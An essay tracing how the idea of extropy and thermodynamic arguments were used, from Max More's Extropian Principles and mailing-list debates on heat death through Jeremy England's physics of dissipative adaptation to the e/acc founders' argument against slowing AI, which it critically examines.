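Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) removed diversity and opportunity from its definition of extropy. These were the two items that most clearly concerned how people live together. Diversity still appeared in a new principle called Open Society. The other changes brought the definition closer to physics than More probably wanted. It now applied to any system and included order, so a perfect crystal could have some extropy and Wiener's ant colony could have much more.

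The 2003 wording excludes the crystal, which is neither alive nor an organization. It also requires that order be functional, and function depends on a purpose, as efficiency did for Ostwald. The ant colony still qualifies, though it would score badly on drive for improvement. Including that drive also partly answers Sandberg's complaint, because a society that has stopped trying to improve now has less extropy, however clever its members are. With "information" removed, nothing in the definition has a standard unit any longer.

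By then More was using the word differently. Nearly every principle of 2003 begins "Extropy means", and elsewhere he makes "extropy" the subject of verbs such as "recognizes", "entails" and "affirms". He had to explain that this was shorthand for what people do when they act on the principles, and that extropy was not "a real entity or force". The Extropy Institute, which he and Bell had set up, described extropy on its website as "a symbol for continued progress".

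### Boundless expansion

Though definitions of extropy contained less and less physics, the word was still useful in the principles. In the early 1990s there were five, which members remembered by the phrase "Best do it so": Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order.

In version 2.6, Boundless Expansion begins with personal aims such as wisdom and an unlimited lifespan, moves on to removing political and biological limits, and ends with expansion into the universe. It describes a history in which mindless matter gave rise to chemical reactions, then to instinct, and finally to conscious learning. More wrote that Extropians seek to "sustain and quicken this evolutionary process of expanding extropy". This is the closest he came to presenting his values as the direction in which nature was already moving. He did not argue that people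 should speed up the process because it is natural, and could hardly have done so, since the same document rejects "natural" limits on lifespan as absurd. In 1998 he kept the sentence about quickening evolution but cut "of expanding extropy".

The principle also answered the argument that growth has limits. More wrote that resource limits "are not immutable". His argument relied mainly on prices. As a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. Optical fibre, for example, replaced a lot of copper in telephone networks. In More's view, this removed "any need for a brake on growth and progress". He also expected migration into space to provide far more energy and material. Among the ten books he most recommended was Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, which argues that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful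 over time.

This is a fair reply to much of what Georgescu-Roegen wrote about ploughs and Cadillacs. How much useful material the Earth holds depends partly on what people know how to do with it, and nobody in 1971 could have made a complete list. But a price is useful only if somebody has to pay it, and a factory that releases smoke uses up clean air without paying for it. More's answer, which he gave to the journalist Jim McClellan, was to make the oceans and the air private property, so that polluters would have to pay the owners (McClellan 1995, *The Tomorrow People*). Economists take the general idea seriously, but it is hard to control who uses the air, and somebody would have to decide who the first owners would be.

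Prices cannot make energy use boundless either. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7 per cent a year, human power use would equal the output of the Sun in about 1,800 years. It would equal the output of a hundred billion Suns about 1,500 years after that, long before a ship travelling at the speed of light could cross the galaxy. The volume of space that a civilization can reach at a fixed speed grows only with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually overtakes it. These limits do not conflict with wisdom or personal growth, which More said were mostly what he had meant. He toned the claim down in later versions. He wrote in 1998 that Extropians saw "no shortage of resources to allow growth", and in 2003 that they could "continue to find resources" and combine "mindful growth" with a good environment.

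### Spontaneous order

The principle of Spontaneous Order came later. Hal Finney, a programmer who had been on the list since 1991, looked up that year's principles and found one called Cooperative Diversity in its place. In a message that More quoted in August 1996, Finney wondered whether the older name was better, since in a sense everything that happens without a miracle is spontaneous.

An order is spontaneous if it arises from the separate actions of many parts without anyone planning the whole. More's examples included biological evolution, the self-regulation of ecosystems, the working of the brain and markets for computer time, and he wrote that the free market embodies the same principle. He argued, as the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had, that market prices contain more information than any person or organization could collect. For example, when a frost ruins a coffee harvest,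 the price of coffee rises, and people on another continent drink less of it without having heard about the frost.

More's reading list also included *Order Out of Chaos*, by the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, which describes how a flow of energy can produce patterns in matter. If you gently heat a thin layer of oil from below, the heat conducts through it. Once the bottom is hotter than the top by a certain amount, the oil starts to circulate in regular cells, though nothing directs it. According to McClellan, More thought such discoveries in some ways supported his economics. He said they suggested a need for "a dynamic system that can keep reconfiguring itself", with no central authority setting prices or drawing up a national medical plan.

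The convection cells in the oil show that order can arise without a planner, but not that unplanned order is good for the people who live in it. Traffic jams and bank runs also form spontaneously and can last for hours. Hayek's case for prices is an economic argument about what buyers and sellers know, and it would be just as strong if oil never formed cells. More himself wrote that planned and spontaneous orders both have their place. So one has to judge each medical plan on its merits rather than by analogy with convection.

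*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, an undated document by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, took the analogy further. It describes evolution as variation followed by selection, and claims that conservatives dislike variation while modern liberals dislike selection because they will not let any person or idea fail. Extropians accept both, and so oppose enforced equality of outcome as a cause of "stagnation and stasis". But losing a job is different from a mutation failing, and evolutionary biology does not settle how generous unemployment benefit should be. The FAQ treats thermodynamics carefully, explaining that extropy is the opposite of entropy in the loose sense of the word, and that evolution increases order through a more widespread increase in disorder.

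Some subscribers noticed that "spontaneous order" had two meanings. In September 1996 Jeff Dee wrote that the phrase had made him think of complexity theory and evolution, until he saw that Extropians generally used it for a way of organizing society. In an exchange that More quoted, Sandberg replied that society was merely the application that interested most of them, and that the idea also mattered for medicine and AI. More was already finding the principle troublesome. He told the list that deciding what to do about it had delayed version 3.0, and that he would replace the principle with Self-Ownership.

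In the end he used three principles, Open Society, Self-Direction and Rational Thinking. Version 3.0 defends free speech, voluntary exchange and the rule of law on the grounds that power corrupts and that societies learn by criticism and experiment. It says that Extropians do not regard any particular economic structure as an end in itself. These politics are more moderate than those of 1996, and a reader can assess them without an opinion on self-organization. *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a message to the list, complained in capital letters that Boundless Expansion and Spontaneous Order had been among the three favourite principles "that I have been chanting over the years". It found the replacements redundant, boring and close to common sense.

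### Heat death

*Extropy* magazine took up thermodynamics early. Its sixth issue carried Michael Price's "The Thermodynamics of Death", which discusses whether the laws of thermodynamics restrict the scientific search for immortality, according to the LessWrong post *extropy magazine review*. People who hope to live forever have reason to worry about the end of the universe, but the second law does not prevent a lifespan of a thousand or a million years. A body can repair itself as long as it has free energy, somewhere to release its heat and a working repair mechanism, and humans age because their repair mechanism does not work well enough.

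On the mailing list, discussion of infinite lifespans turned to cosmology. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson had argued that life could last for ever in a universe that always expands, even with a finite store of energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature, so thinking takes less energy as the universe cools. If each thought uses half as much energy as the one before, an endless series of thoughts uses only twice as much as the first. Dyson's creatures could keep thinking for ever by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for longer and longer.

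John K. Clark doubted that this would work. In *Entropy in an open universe*, Clark (1997) said that by immortality he meant an infinite number of thoughts, and that he did not care whether digestion continued for eternity. He argued that engines in a very cold universe would have to be enormous because they would have to exploit tiny differences in temperature. A brain that size would be slow, because signals between its parts cannot travel faster than light. The light in such a universe would also have wavelengths of a billion miles or more, so even a simple antenna to catch it would be astronomically large.

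Clark preferred a proposal by another physicist, Frank Tipler, which requires a universe that eventually collapses. Tipler supposed that intelligent life would steer the collapse so that one part of the sky was always hotter than the rest, and would use the temperature difference to run engines, much as life on Earth depends on the difference between the hot Sun and cold space. The available energy would grow without limit as the universe shrank. Signals would also have less and less distance to travel, so a computer could perform infinitely many steps before the end. The inhabitants would experience infinite time, although a clock outside the universe, if one could exist, would measure only a finite time.

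On this view, Clark wrote, entropy is "only a problem if it ever stops increasing". This is sound thermodynamics, because thinking needs free energy and must stop at heat death. On Clark's account, immortality requires a universe in which entropy can increase without limit, so it is odd for a movement to see itself as fighting entropy.

Clark admitted that his argument was irrelevant if the universe would expand forever, which was starting to look likely. Within months, two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion is speeding up, which made a collapse seem much less probable. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman soon pointed out that this was also a problem for Dyson, because a universe in steadily accelerating expansion never cools to absolute zero. The energy needed for each thought then stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

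Subscribers returned to the subject in December 1998. Billy Brown wrote that clever tricks could keep a civilization going for a very long time, but that nobody can reverse entropy. Sandberg (1998) replied that a colder universe also has less noise, so weaker signals get through and energy once too disordered to use becomes useful. He wrote that everything depends on which factor grows fastest, which is tricky to calculate in advance. Brown (1998) accepted this for the short term, meaning the next 10⁵⁰ years. After that, he thought, neighbouring particles would be light years apart and nobody could build anything complex enough to be alive.

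The two men disagreed about a date some 10⁴⁰ times more distant than the death of the Sun, which is about five billion years away. They argued about what physics allows, took the wish to survive as given, and drew no advice from the answer.

### "Fighting entropy" in the newspapers

The press described extropy more simply. In the Observer's cover story of 26 March 1995, McClellan called it "the opposite of entropy" and grouped entropy with "all that doomy stuff" about finite resources and the heat death of the universe. Six days later the Ottawa Citizen (1995) printed much of the same material. By McClellan's count, the movement had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 or so people on its mailing list. Many more people must therefore have read the word in a newspaper than in any version of the Principles.

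Machado had already used the slogan in the title of an essay on her web page, "Five Things You Can Do To Fight Entropy Now". She told McClellan that the five were caring for your mind, caring for your body, planning your finances, learning to defend yourself and signing a contract for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Only cryonics would lower anyone's thermodynamic entropy by much, and making the liquid nitrogen would raise entropy elsewhere by more. Exercise makes a body produce entropy faster. The advice is mostly sensible, but the reason to follow it is that illness, poverty and death are bad for people, not that it lowers entropy.

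More told the same reporter, "Our ideas don't require any new physics to work." He was talking about technologies such as uploading, the proposed transfer of a mind to a computer. His ethics do not depend on any physics, new or established.

### Why anyone should want more

The Principles are a list of values, so they don't have to derive an "ought" from an "is". Version 3.0 says that they are not "absolute truths or universal values", and in 2003 More told readers that they were free to reject any of them. Ostwald, Odum and Rifkin had all claimed more authority for their rules. More acknowledged that his tentative approach took away some of the Principles' emotional power, but he thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

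The word "extropy" had some persuasive power because hardly anyone is in favour of decay. Describing growth, free markets and longer lives as the opposite of entropy suggests that their critics favour decay. Removing the entropy language shows how much an argument depends on it. "People should be able to live longer, because most of them want to and still have things to do" is just as persuasive without it, but "A national medical plan is entropic" becomes a complaint about central planning, which needs evidence about hospitals.

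Dropping the word "extropy" does not answer Burkhead's question about why anyone should want more of it. The best answer in the Principles is More's 2003 remark that extropy represents "all that contributes to our flourishing". Flourishing has been a central idea in ethics since Aristotle, and it gives a reason to want intelligence and vitality, which are parts of a good life or help people to lead one. It also explains why nobody should want such qualities without qualification. A swindler's intelligence makes other people's lives worse, and a company's drive for improvement can exhaust its staff.

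The Principles also value freedom, which can override extropy. Version 2.6 rejects coercion even for "the good of the whole". If a government could raise a culture's intelligence by forcing everyone to study, this would increase extropy as defined, but the Principles would forbid it. Yet none of the four definitions of extropy mentions freedom. The closest term is "opportunity", which More removed in 1998.

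People can also disagree about flourishing. Someone who thinks a life is better because it ends, or who prefers contentment to perpetual improvement, rejects much of what More valued. They may have made no mistake about entropy, and to change their mind, More would have to argue about what makes a life go well.

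## Jeremy England's physics of adaptation, 2013 to the present

More's ethics did not depend on physics, but the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) cite a physical theory that Jeremy England developed as a physicist at MIT. England wanted to know why matter driven by a steady outside supply of energy sometimes settles into arrangements that look suited to that supply. In 2013 he published a minimum for the heat that anything must give off to copy itself. In 2016 he and two colleagues published the paper that the e/acc founders cite, which gives a formula for how likely driven matter is to reach one arrangement compared with another.

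### The odds against running backwards

Both results start from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose you could film every atom in some process and then play the film in reverse. Newton's laws allow the reversed film as readily as the original, yet nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself. Crooks's relation gives the odds:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the process releases into surroundings at temperature T, and k is Boltzmann's constant, so Q/kT is the entropy the surroundings gain, in units of k. P(reverse) is the chance that the system retraces its steps if it starts from its final state with every velocity reversed and any outside force replayed backwards.

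At 300 K, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about the energy of a molecule's random jostling. A molecular event that releases 1 kT of heat is only 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, so it often runs backwards. At 10 kT, the ratio is 22,000. Splitting a molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells use, releases about 20 kT, which makes the ratio nearly 500 million. When a one-gram paper clip falls one centimetre and comes to rest, it releases about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ kT, and the ratio is e raised to that power.

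The relation compares a process only with its own reverse. Burning petrol releases a great deal of heat and is astronomically more likely than the reverse reaction, but a sealed can of petrol may sit in a garage for years. Whether it burns depends on whether there is a spark to ignite it.

### The heat cost of making a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the relation to things that copy themselves. He began with two descriptions of a flask of broth. In state I the flask holds one healthy bacterium about to divide, and in state II it holds two. Each description fits a vast number of arrangements of the atoms. Averaging Crooks's relation over all the paths from I to II gives

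P(II → I) / P(I → II) = ⟨e^(−ΔS)⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over paths. ΔS is the total entropy a path produces in the flask and its surroundings, in units of k.

The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. (The average of e⁰ and e² is 4.2, for example, whereas e¹ is 2.7.) The right-hand side is therefore at least e to the power of minus the mean ΔS, and taking logarithms gives

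mean ΔS ≥ ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)]

If I and II each included every possible arrangement, both probabilities would be 1 and the limit would be zero, as in the ordinary second law. A change that is hard to undo has a stricter limit.

To apply this to growth, England supposed that a replicator makes a copy of itself at a rate g, and that a new copy falls back into the ingredients it came from at a rate δ. In a short time dt the two probabilities are g dt and δ dt, so

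ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

A replicator that copies itself a thousand times as fast as its copies revert must produce at least 6.9 k of entropy per copy. The inequality also means the growth rate g can be at most δe^ΔS, where δ is the rate at which copies revert and ΔS is the entropy produced per copy, in units of k. Dissipating more raises this limit but does not by itself make a replicator grow faster, so the inequality does not support one reading of the paper, that heat makes organisms fitter. For example, a bacterium with a faulty enzyme that burned sugar uselessly would give off more heat and probably grow more slowly.

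England pointed out that, for a given release of heat, a molecule that falls apart more easily can copy itself faster. He used the example of an RNA molecule that researchers had evolved in the laboratory to copy itself once an hour. An RNA bond lasts about four years in water. From this he estimated that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. A DNA bond lasts about 30 million years, so DNA would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole to copy itself by the same reaction at the same speed, which is more than the reaction supplies. Cells copy their DNA much faster by using enzymes and extra fuel. England suggested that RNA's fragility may have been an advantage to the first replicators.

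### How close E. coli comes

For a whole bacterium, England needed the probability that two cells would turn back into one cell and the food used to make the other. Nobody can calculate this, so he argued that it must be smaller than the probability that water would break every peptide bond in a cell within the 20 minutes of one division. Peptide bonds link the building blocks of proteins. Each lasts about 600 years, and an E. coli cell has about 1.6 billion of them. England also accounted for the surviving cell, which must end up no further grown than it started, and put the overall probability at no more than e^(−6.7 × 10¹⁰).

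This implies a minimum of 42 kT of heat for each peptide bond. Experimenters have measured 220 kT, or about 1.5 billionths of a joule per division, so E. coli gives off less than six times the minimum. In his preprint a year earlier, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) had calculated the odds of the same disintegration differently and found that E. coli gives off less than three times the minimum. By his estimate, putting the molecules of a new cell in order requires at most 10 kT per bond. Most of the minimum comes from how unlikely a finished bacterium is to break down into the broth it grew from.

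MIT News reported that E. coli replicates nearly as efficiently as possible. England admired how little heat the bacterium gives off for what it does, which is closer to Ostwald's view of waste than to any preference for entropy. He added that the second law might allow E. coli to grow much faster while giving off the same amount of heat. The speed of its protein-making machinery may be what limits its growth.

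### Does the bound limit anything?

Early scrutiny was favourable. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's relation by a different route and concluded that it rested on serious physical ideas. But the application of the general relation to the growth and decay of replicators turned out to be weaker. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) accepted the framework but argued that the rates g and δ cannot both have their usual biological meanings.

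Suppose a molecule X copies itself by using up an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X. In the exact reverse, two X molecules must meet, and one turns the other back into A. With ten times as many X molecules, copying goes ten times as fast, but the reverse goes a hundred times as fast. England's growth equation instead assumes a fixed decay rate per molecule, which requires each X to turn back into A by itself. If X can do that, A can also turn into X by itself. Kolchinsky showed that thermodynamics links the copying and spontaneous reactions, so that if most X molecules decayed alone, most new ones would form alone too; X would then hardly be a replicator.

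Real replicators mostly decay into something other than their ingredients, and dead bacteria, for example, do not become sugar and oxygen. Death can happen at a fixed rate per cell, but it is a separate process from replication run backwards, so the heat released by replication does not limit the ratio of the death rate to the growth rate. E. coli cells die at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation. Putting that rate into the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 k of entropy per division, less than splitting one ATP molecule produces, while the actual figure is about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k.

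England had tried to close this gap by assuming that reverting to ingredients is always slower than breaking down into waste. Kolchinsky found that this assumption can fail even for RNA. When pyrophosphate, the by-product of copying, is plentiful enough, the reverse reaction can take RNA apart at about a minute per unit, compared with England's figure of four years for breakdown by water.

The inequality between entropy production and the odds of reversal still holds, but these objections rule out the popular reading of the 2013 paper as a law connecting the heat an organism gives off to how fast it multiplies and dies. The figure of "less than six times" for E. coli also depends on comparing two events so improbable that nobody will ever observe either.

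### Choosing between two end states

The 2013 inequality sets a minimum cost for a change that has already been specified. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took up the harder question of which change will happen. Suppose matter starts in some state, and an outside force that varies in time, which physicists call a drive, acts on it for a while. It might end up in arrangement A or arrangement B. In slightly simplified form, the formula is

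ln [P(A)/P(B)] = −ΔF/kT + ln(R_A/R_B) + Δ⟨W⟩/kT − ΔΦ

where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. If the right-hand side is positive, A is the more likely outcome.

F is the free energy of each arrangement. Without a drive, and with enough time, matter tends to settle into arrangements of low free energy, so −ΔF/kT is the standard textbook equilibrium weight.

R is the chance of the system returning to its starting arrangement in the same amount of time, with velocities flipped and the drive replayed in reverse. R mostly measures how high the barriers between arrangements are. A low barrier makes it easier to cross in both directions, so an arrangement is easier to reach if it is easier to leave.

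W is the work that the system absorbs from the drive along the way and gives off as heat, and ⟨W⟩ is its mean. This term made the paper famous. How much work a system absorbs depends on its arrangement. A clump of atoms has natural frequencies, which change when the atoms are rearranged. If a few arrangements out of a great many happen to have frequencies that match the drive's, they absorb far more energy, as a swing does when pushed in time with its motion, and paths that pass through them become more likely.

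Φ measures how unreliable the dissipation is:

Φ = ⟨W⟩/kT + ln⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩

Φ is zero if every path to the arrangement dissipates the same amount, and positive otherwise. If half the paths to A dissipate 20 kT and the other half dissipate nothing, then in units of kT the mean is 10 and Φ is 9.3, so the last two terms together contribute only 0.7. They would contribute more for an arrangement that the system always reaches by dissipating 1 kT. Perunov, Marsland and England wrote in the 2014 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* that their theory therefore does not predict a path that maximizes mean dissipation alone. They noted that a driven system produces much of its heat by cycling through the same states, which raises the mean and Φ together without any net change in the system.

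The argument for adaptation compares arrangements with the same equilibrium weight and ease of return. Among these equally ordered and accessible arrangements, the more likely ones will have formed through exceptionally large and reliable dissipation. England calls this dissipative adaptation. It needs no genes, reproduction or natural selection. Perunov and colleagues admitted that without these it remained "quite a mystery" how matter comes to absorb energy from its surroundings better.

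### When the bigger dissipator loses

Perunov and colleagues illustrated the formula with a particle that hops between three valleys in a row. It starts in the middle one, and a barrier of, say, 10 kT separates it from the valley on each side. The right valley and its barrier stay fixed. On the left, a drive raises and lowers the valley and its barrier together by 5 kT, many times between hops. Because they move together, the climb back from the left valley is always 10 kT, the same as from the right. But the climb from the middle into the left valley varies between 5 and 15 kT, and the particle mostly crosses when the barrier is low.

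Over a full cycle, the particle hops left 27 times as often as right. The left valley is usually low when the particle hops into it, so a hop to the left gives off about 4.5 kT of heat on average, while a hop to the right gives off none. The more likely hop dissipates more heat, as the argument for adaptation predicts.

Now raise the left barrier by another 5 kT and leave everything else as it was. Hops to the left dissipate just as much as before, but they are 148 times rarer, and the particle is 5.5 times as likely to go right. The terms of the formula, each for left minus right, come out as follows (at a moment in the cycle when the two valleys are level):

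| Term | Equal barriers | Left barrier 5 kT higher |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium weight | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of the reverse path | 0 | −5.0 |
| Mean dissipated work | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Fluctuations | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Sum | +3.3 | −1.7 |
| More likely outcome | Left, by 27 to 1 | Right, by 5.5 to 1 |

The extra 5 kT is roughly half the energy of a hydrogen bond between two water molecules. Barriers in ordinary chemistry often differ by many times that amount, so in a real mixture the ease of return can readily outweigh the dissipation.

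The result also depends on how long one waits. Given unlimited time, the particle would spend 27 times as long in the left valley as in the right, even with the higher barrier, because a high barrier slows its exit from the valley as well as its entry. That favours England's idea for matter that has been driven steadily for a very long time. But waiting times grow exponentially with barrier height, so many arrangements that would absorb energy well will not form within the age of the universe.

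The ease of return also poses a practical problem, because calculating it requires the rate of every possible transition in the system. Anyone who knew all those rates could predict the outcome without the formula. As Perunov and colleagues conceded, "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". The calculation takes a few minutes for three valleys, but nobody can do it for a pond, let alone an economy.

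### England's caveats

The idea reached the public in a stronger form. In January 2014, England told Quanta Magazine that if you shine light on a random clump of atoms for long enough, it should not be so surprising that you get a plant. A plain-language summary of the 2016 paper by Perunov and colleagues describes the probability of reaching a state as proportional to the energy flow along the way, and leaves out the other terms.

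England was much more careful in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). He wrote that the idea should seem too simple to be true, and that reality was more complicated even in principle. The averages in the formula are hard to estimate because rare paths that dissipate far less than usual can dominate them.

England's more important caveat is that an arrangement with a history of absorbing work may later stop absorbing it. If a singer holds a note at the natural frequency of a wine glass, the glass absorbs more and more energy until it shatters, and the pieces no longer resonate. England wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". So dissipation does not necessarily increase over time. Close to equilibrium, the theory agrees with Prigogine's earlier result that dissipation falls as a system settles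 into the steady state that produces the least entropy its circumstances allow.

*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) notes that a path that absorbs work is likelier than its own reverse, but that this does not make it likelier than a different path from the same starting point. The review calls the link between the equations and adaptation still somewhat controversial.

Not everyone who cites the theory heeds these warnings. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) claims that England and his colleagues showed rigorously that driven systems tend to dissipate work "ever more effectively". England had ruled that out as a general rule ten years earlier. The paper makes a better point about survival. A purely dissipative structure, such as a convection cell, uses up the temperature difference that sustains it as fast as possible. A living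 thing has to direct some of its energy into preserving the conditions it depends on, and neither a high rate of dissipation nor a history of it guarantees that.

### Simulations, robots and proteins

England and his colleagues tested the idea in systems simple enough to measure. Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England (2017) simulated particles that jostled in a fluid, forming and breaking springy bonds while a periodic force shook them. The bonded structures came to resonate at the frequency of the force, and the extra work they absorbed helped to stabilize them. This is dissipative adaptation much as England described it, but the researchers had designed the simulation so that structures tuned to the force were possible and the particles could reach them.

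In the same year Jordan Horowitz and England simulated mixtures of 25 chemicals with reactions connected at random. An outside energy source could drive some of the reactions, but it drove them hard only at rare combinations of concentrations. The networks tended towards extremes. Many runs settled near equilibrium and drew little energy, while others reached the rare combinations at which they drew nearly as much as possible, and did so more often than chance would suggest.

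Pavel Chvykov, England and others (2021) moved from simulation to robots. They put three small machines with flapping arms inside a ring. None could walk, but they pushed one another about when their arms touched. When the arms repeated a fixed pattern, the group kept falling into a few orderly dances, and a different pattern produced different dances. When the experimenters made the flapping more random, the order disappeared. To predict how long the robots would spend in each arrangement, the researchers used a quantity they called rattling, which measures how randomly the flapping knocks the robots around in that arrangement. The robots spent most of their time where rattling was low, for the same reason that sand on a vibrating plate collects where the plate is still.

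This is the best experimental result of the three, and it moves away from the slogan that matter evolves to dissipate more. A low-rattling arrangement is one that the drive disturbs in a regular way or hardly at all, and it need not absorb much energy. The 2021 theory applies only to systems messy enough that their motion looks like a random walk, and England's group did not claim that every system qualifies.

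Some evidence also comes from biochemistry. Esra te Brinke and colleagues (2018) placed FtsZ, a protein bacteria use to divide, inside tiny droplets and supplied it with chemical fuel. The protein formed fibrils that grew longer and then split in two. The researchers called this dissipative adaptation, but explained it by the particular rates at which the protein assembles, uses fuel and diffuses. Their experiment showed that a flow of energy can maintain lifelike structures, which physicists had accepted since Prigogine. It did not test whether England's formula identifies the right structure from many candidates.

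### Counterexamples and recent work

In 2018, Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes argued that there is no general rule that living systems work better when they dissipate more. Their examples were molecular motors, the daily clocks of cells, and the mechanism by which senses adjust to a constant signal, each of which can perform worse when dissipation rises. This is because performance also depends on how often transitions occur in either direction, which dissipation does not determine. For example, pushing a particle harder through a channel lined with hooks can make it get stuck for longer.

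Their paper refutes a conclusion that people often draw from England, that whatever dissipates more must be working better. It does not refute England's formula, because the paper is about efficiency and the formula is about the likelihood of outcomes.

Related research has examined whether dissipative adaptation holds for single atoms and photons. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) modelled an atom with two ground states and one excited state, and sent it single pulses of light. The pulse can lift the atom out of one ground state, and the atom may then drop into the other, where, like the broken glass, it stops absorbing energy. This second state was the best adapted, and it was indeed the one with a history of absorbing the most work and then giving off the most heat.

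*Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) found that a somewhat richer model often, but not always, behaves in the same way. Under some conditions, the pulse that organizes the system best is not the one that requires the most work. The difference is a quantum effect, so it has no direct bearing on bacteria or cities, but it shows that the link between organization and work can fail even in a system with a handful of states. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) studies a standard model of a two-state quantum system in contact with its surroundings.

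Physicists in the wider field have become more interested in what dissipation makes possible. *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) describes dissipation, which earlier generations saw mostly as loss, as a condition for organized behaviour away from equilibrium. That does not make the amount of dissipation a measure of a system's success. According to the paper, progress should come first for restricted classes of systems, because the ways of being out of equilibrium are too varied for one theory to cover yet. If so, the evidence is far from supporting a single principle that applies to everything from molecules to civilizations.

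### What England has said about how to live

England's papers on adaptation contain no advice on conduct, and he has objected to at least one attempt to take a worldview from them. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017), which includes a fictional Jeremy England, a futurist uses England's theory to argue that physics explains life without God, and predicts that technology will absorb humanity. England, who is religiously observant and later became an ordained rabbi, replied in the Wall Street Journal that the idea that physics disproves God rests on a misunderstanding of both science and the Bible. He wrote that scientists model what people can measure and partly predict, but people still have to decide how to face a future that nobody can fully predict.

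England's book *Every Life Is on Fire* (2020) explains the physics for general readers alongside episodes from the Hebrew Bible, including the burning bush that the title refers to. He asks what, if anything, science can contribute to finding a purpose in life, and turns to scripture for guidance on that question. Like More, he looks for his values somewhere other than the second law.

The physics involves a similar division of labour. In the 2012 preprint, England imagined showing every possible arrangement of the atoms in a flask to a microbiologist, who would say how many healthy E. coli each one contained. The physics describes only particles and their positions, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bacterium before anyone can calculate the heat it takes to make another, and the same equations would apply if the microbiologist counted dead bacteria instead.

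## The thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 the founders of e/acc made England's formula the first step in an argument against slowing down AI. England himself did not use it to draw conclusions about how people should live.

In May of that year, someone writing as Swarthy published the movement's first post, and an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement to his followers. Jezos admits the announcement was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as it can and had long supported research into the dangers of AI. In July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* appeared in Jezos's newsletter.

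Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes identified him in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast later that month (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said he had written the movement's manifesto with another anonymous user, bayeslord.

The founders described their notes as "quickly put together", so it would be unfair to expect the precision of a physics paper. But they cover the physics in more detail than the interview, and Verdon was still defending the notes' main claims a year and a half later.

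### From molecules to markets

The three dozen or so points in the *Notes* reduce to seven premises and a conclusion:

| | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matter that captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy is exponentially more likely to exist | Physics |
| 2 | Reproduction, evolution and intelligence are ways for matter to do this | Biology, as a supposed special case of the physics |
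| 3 | Companies and states compete as organisms do, and capitalism is an intelligence that finds energy for civilization | Economics, by analogy with biology |
| 4 | A population adapts faster the more its members vary | Biology |
| 5 | Central control suppresses variety and relies on models too simple for a chaotic system | Economics and control theory |
| 6 | Conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones | Nowhere |
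| 7 | People should follow the "will of the universe" | Nowhere |
| | So people should hasten the growth of civilization and leave new technology, including AI, to the market | Conclusion |

Much of the economics does not depend on the physics. Hayek's case for market prices, for instance, did not rely on a theory of how life began. The founders use the physics to argue that the whole process has a direction, which they then ask people to follow.

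The founders expect intelligence to move from living bodies into machines, and their claim about consciousness is meant to reassure readers who might worry that the machines would feel nothing. They say such "zombies" would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. They give no reason for this, and England's formula has no term for consciousness.

The founders also first write that matter converts free energy into entropy, but when they reach the will of the universe, they write that civilizations convert it into "utility". An oil company that flares unwanted gas converts free energy into entropy just as thoroughly as a hospital that burns the gas for heating, but only the hospital gets much utility from it. Physics has no measure of utility, so the founders need a separate view about which uses of energy are worthwhile, as Ostwald did when he wrote about waste.

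### "Exponentially favors"

The word "exponentially" has a basis in England's formula, where the work that matter absorbs and gives off as heat appears in an exponent. If two outcomes are otherwise equal and one reliably involves 10 kT more dissipation, that outcome is about 22,000 times as likely.

The founders leave out the qualification "otherwise equal". In the formula, the free energy of each outcome, how easily it can be reversed and the unreliability of the dissipation can each outweigh the extra work. The formula also concerns the energy that matter dissipated on its way to an arrangement, whereas the founders write about matter that has become better at capturing energy. England's wine glass, for example, absorbed energy until it shattered but stopped absorbing it afterwards.

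Applying the founders' version to a whole economy gives absurd results. The world used about 6 × 10²⁰ joules in 2025, and one per cent of that is 1.4 × 10³⁹ kT at 300 K. If the work term alone determined the probabilities, a one per cent rise in annual energy use would be e^(1.4 × 10³⁹) times as likely as no rise. Energy use would then never fall, but it fell by about 4 per cent in 2020 during the Covid restrictions. The other terms in the formula must therefore be enormous too, and nobody knows how to calculate them for an economy.

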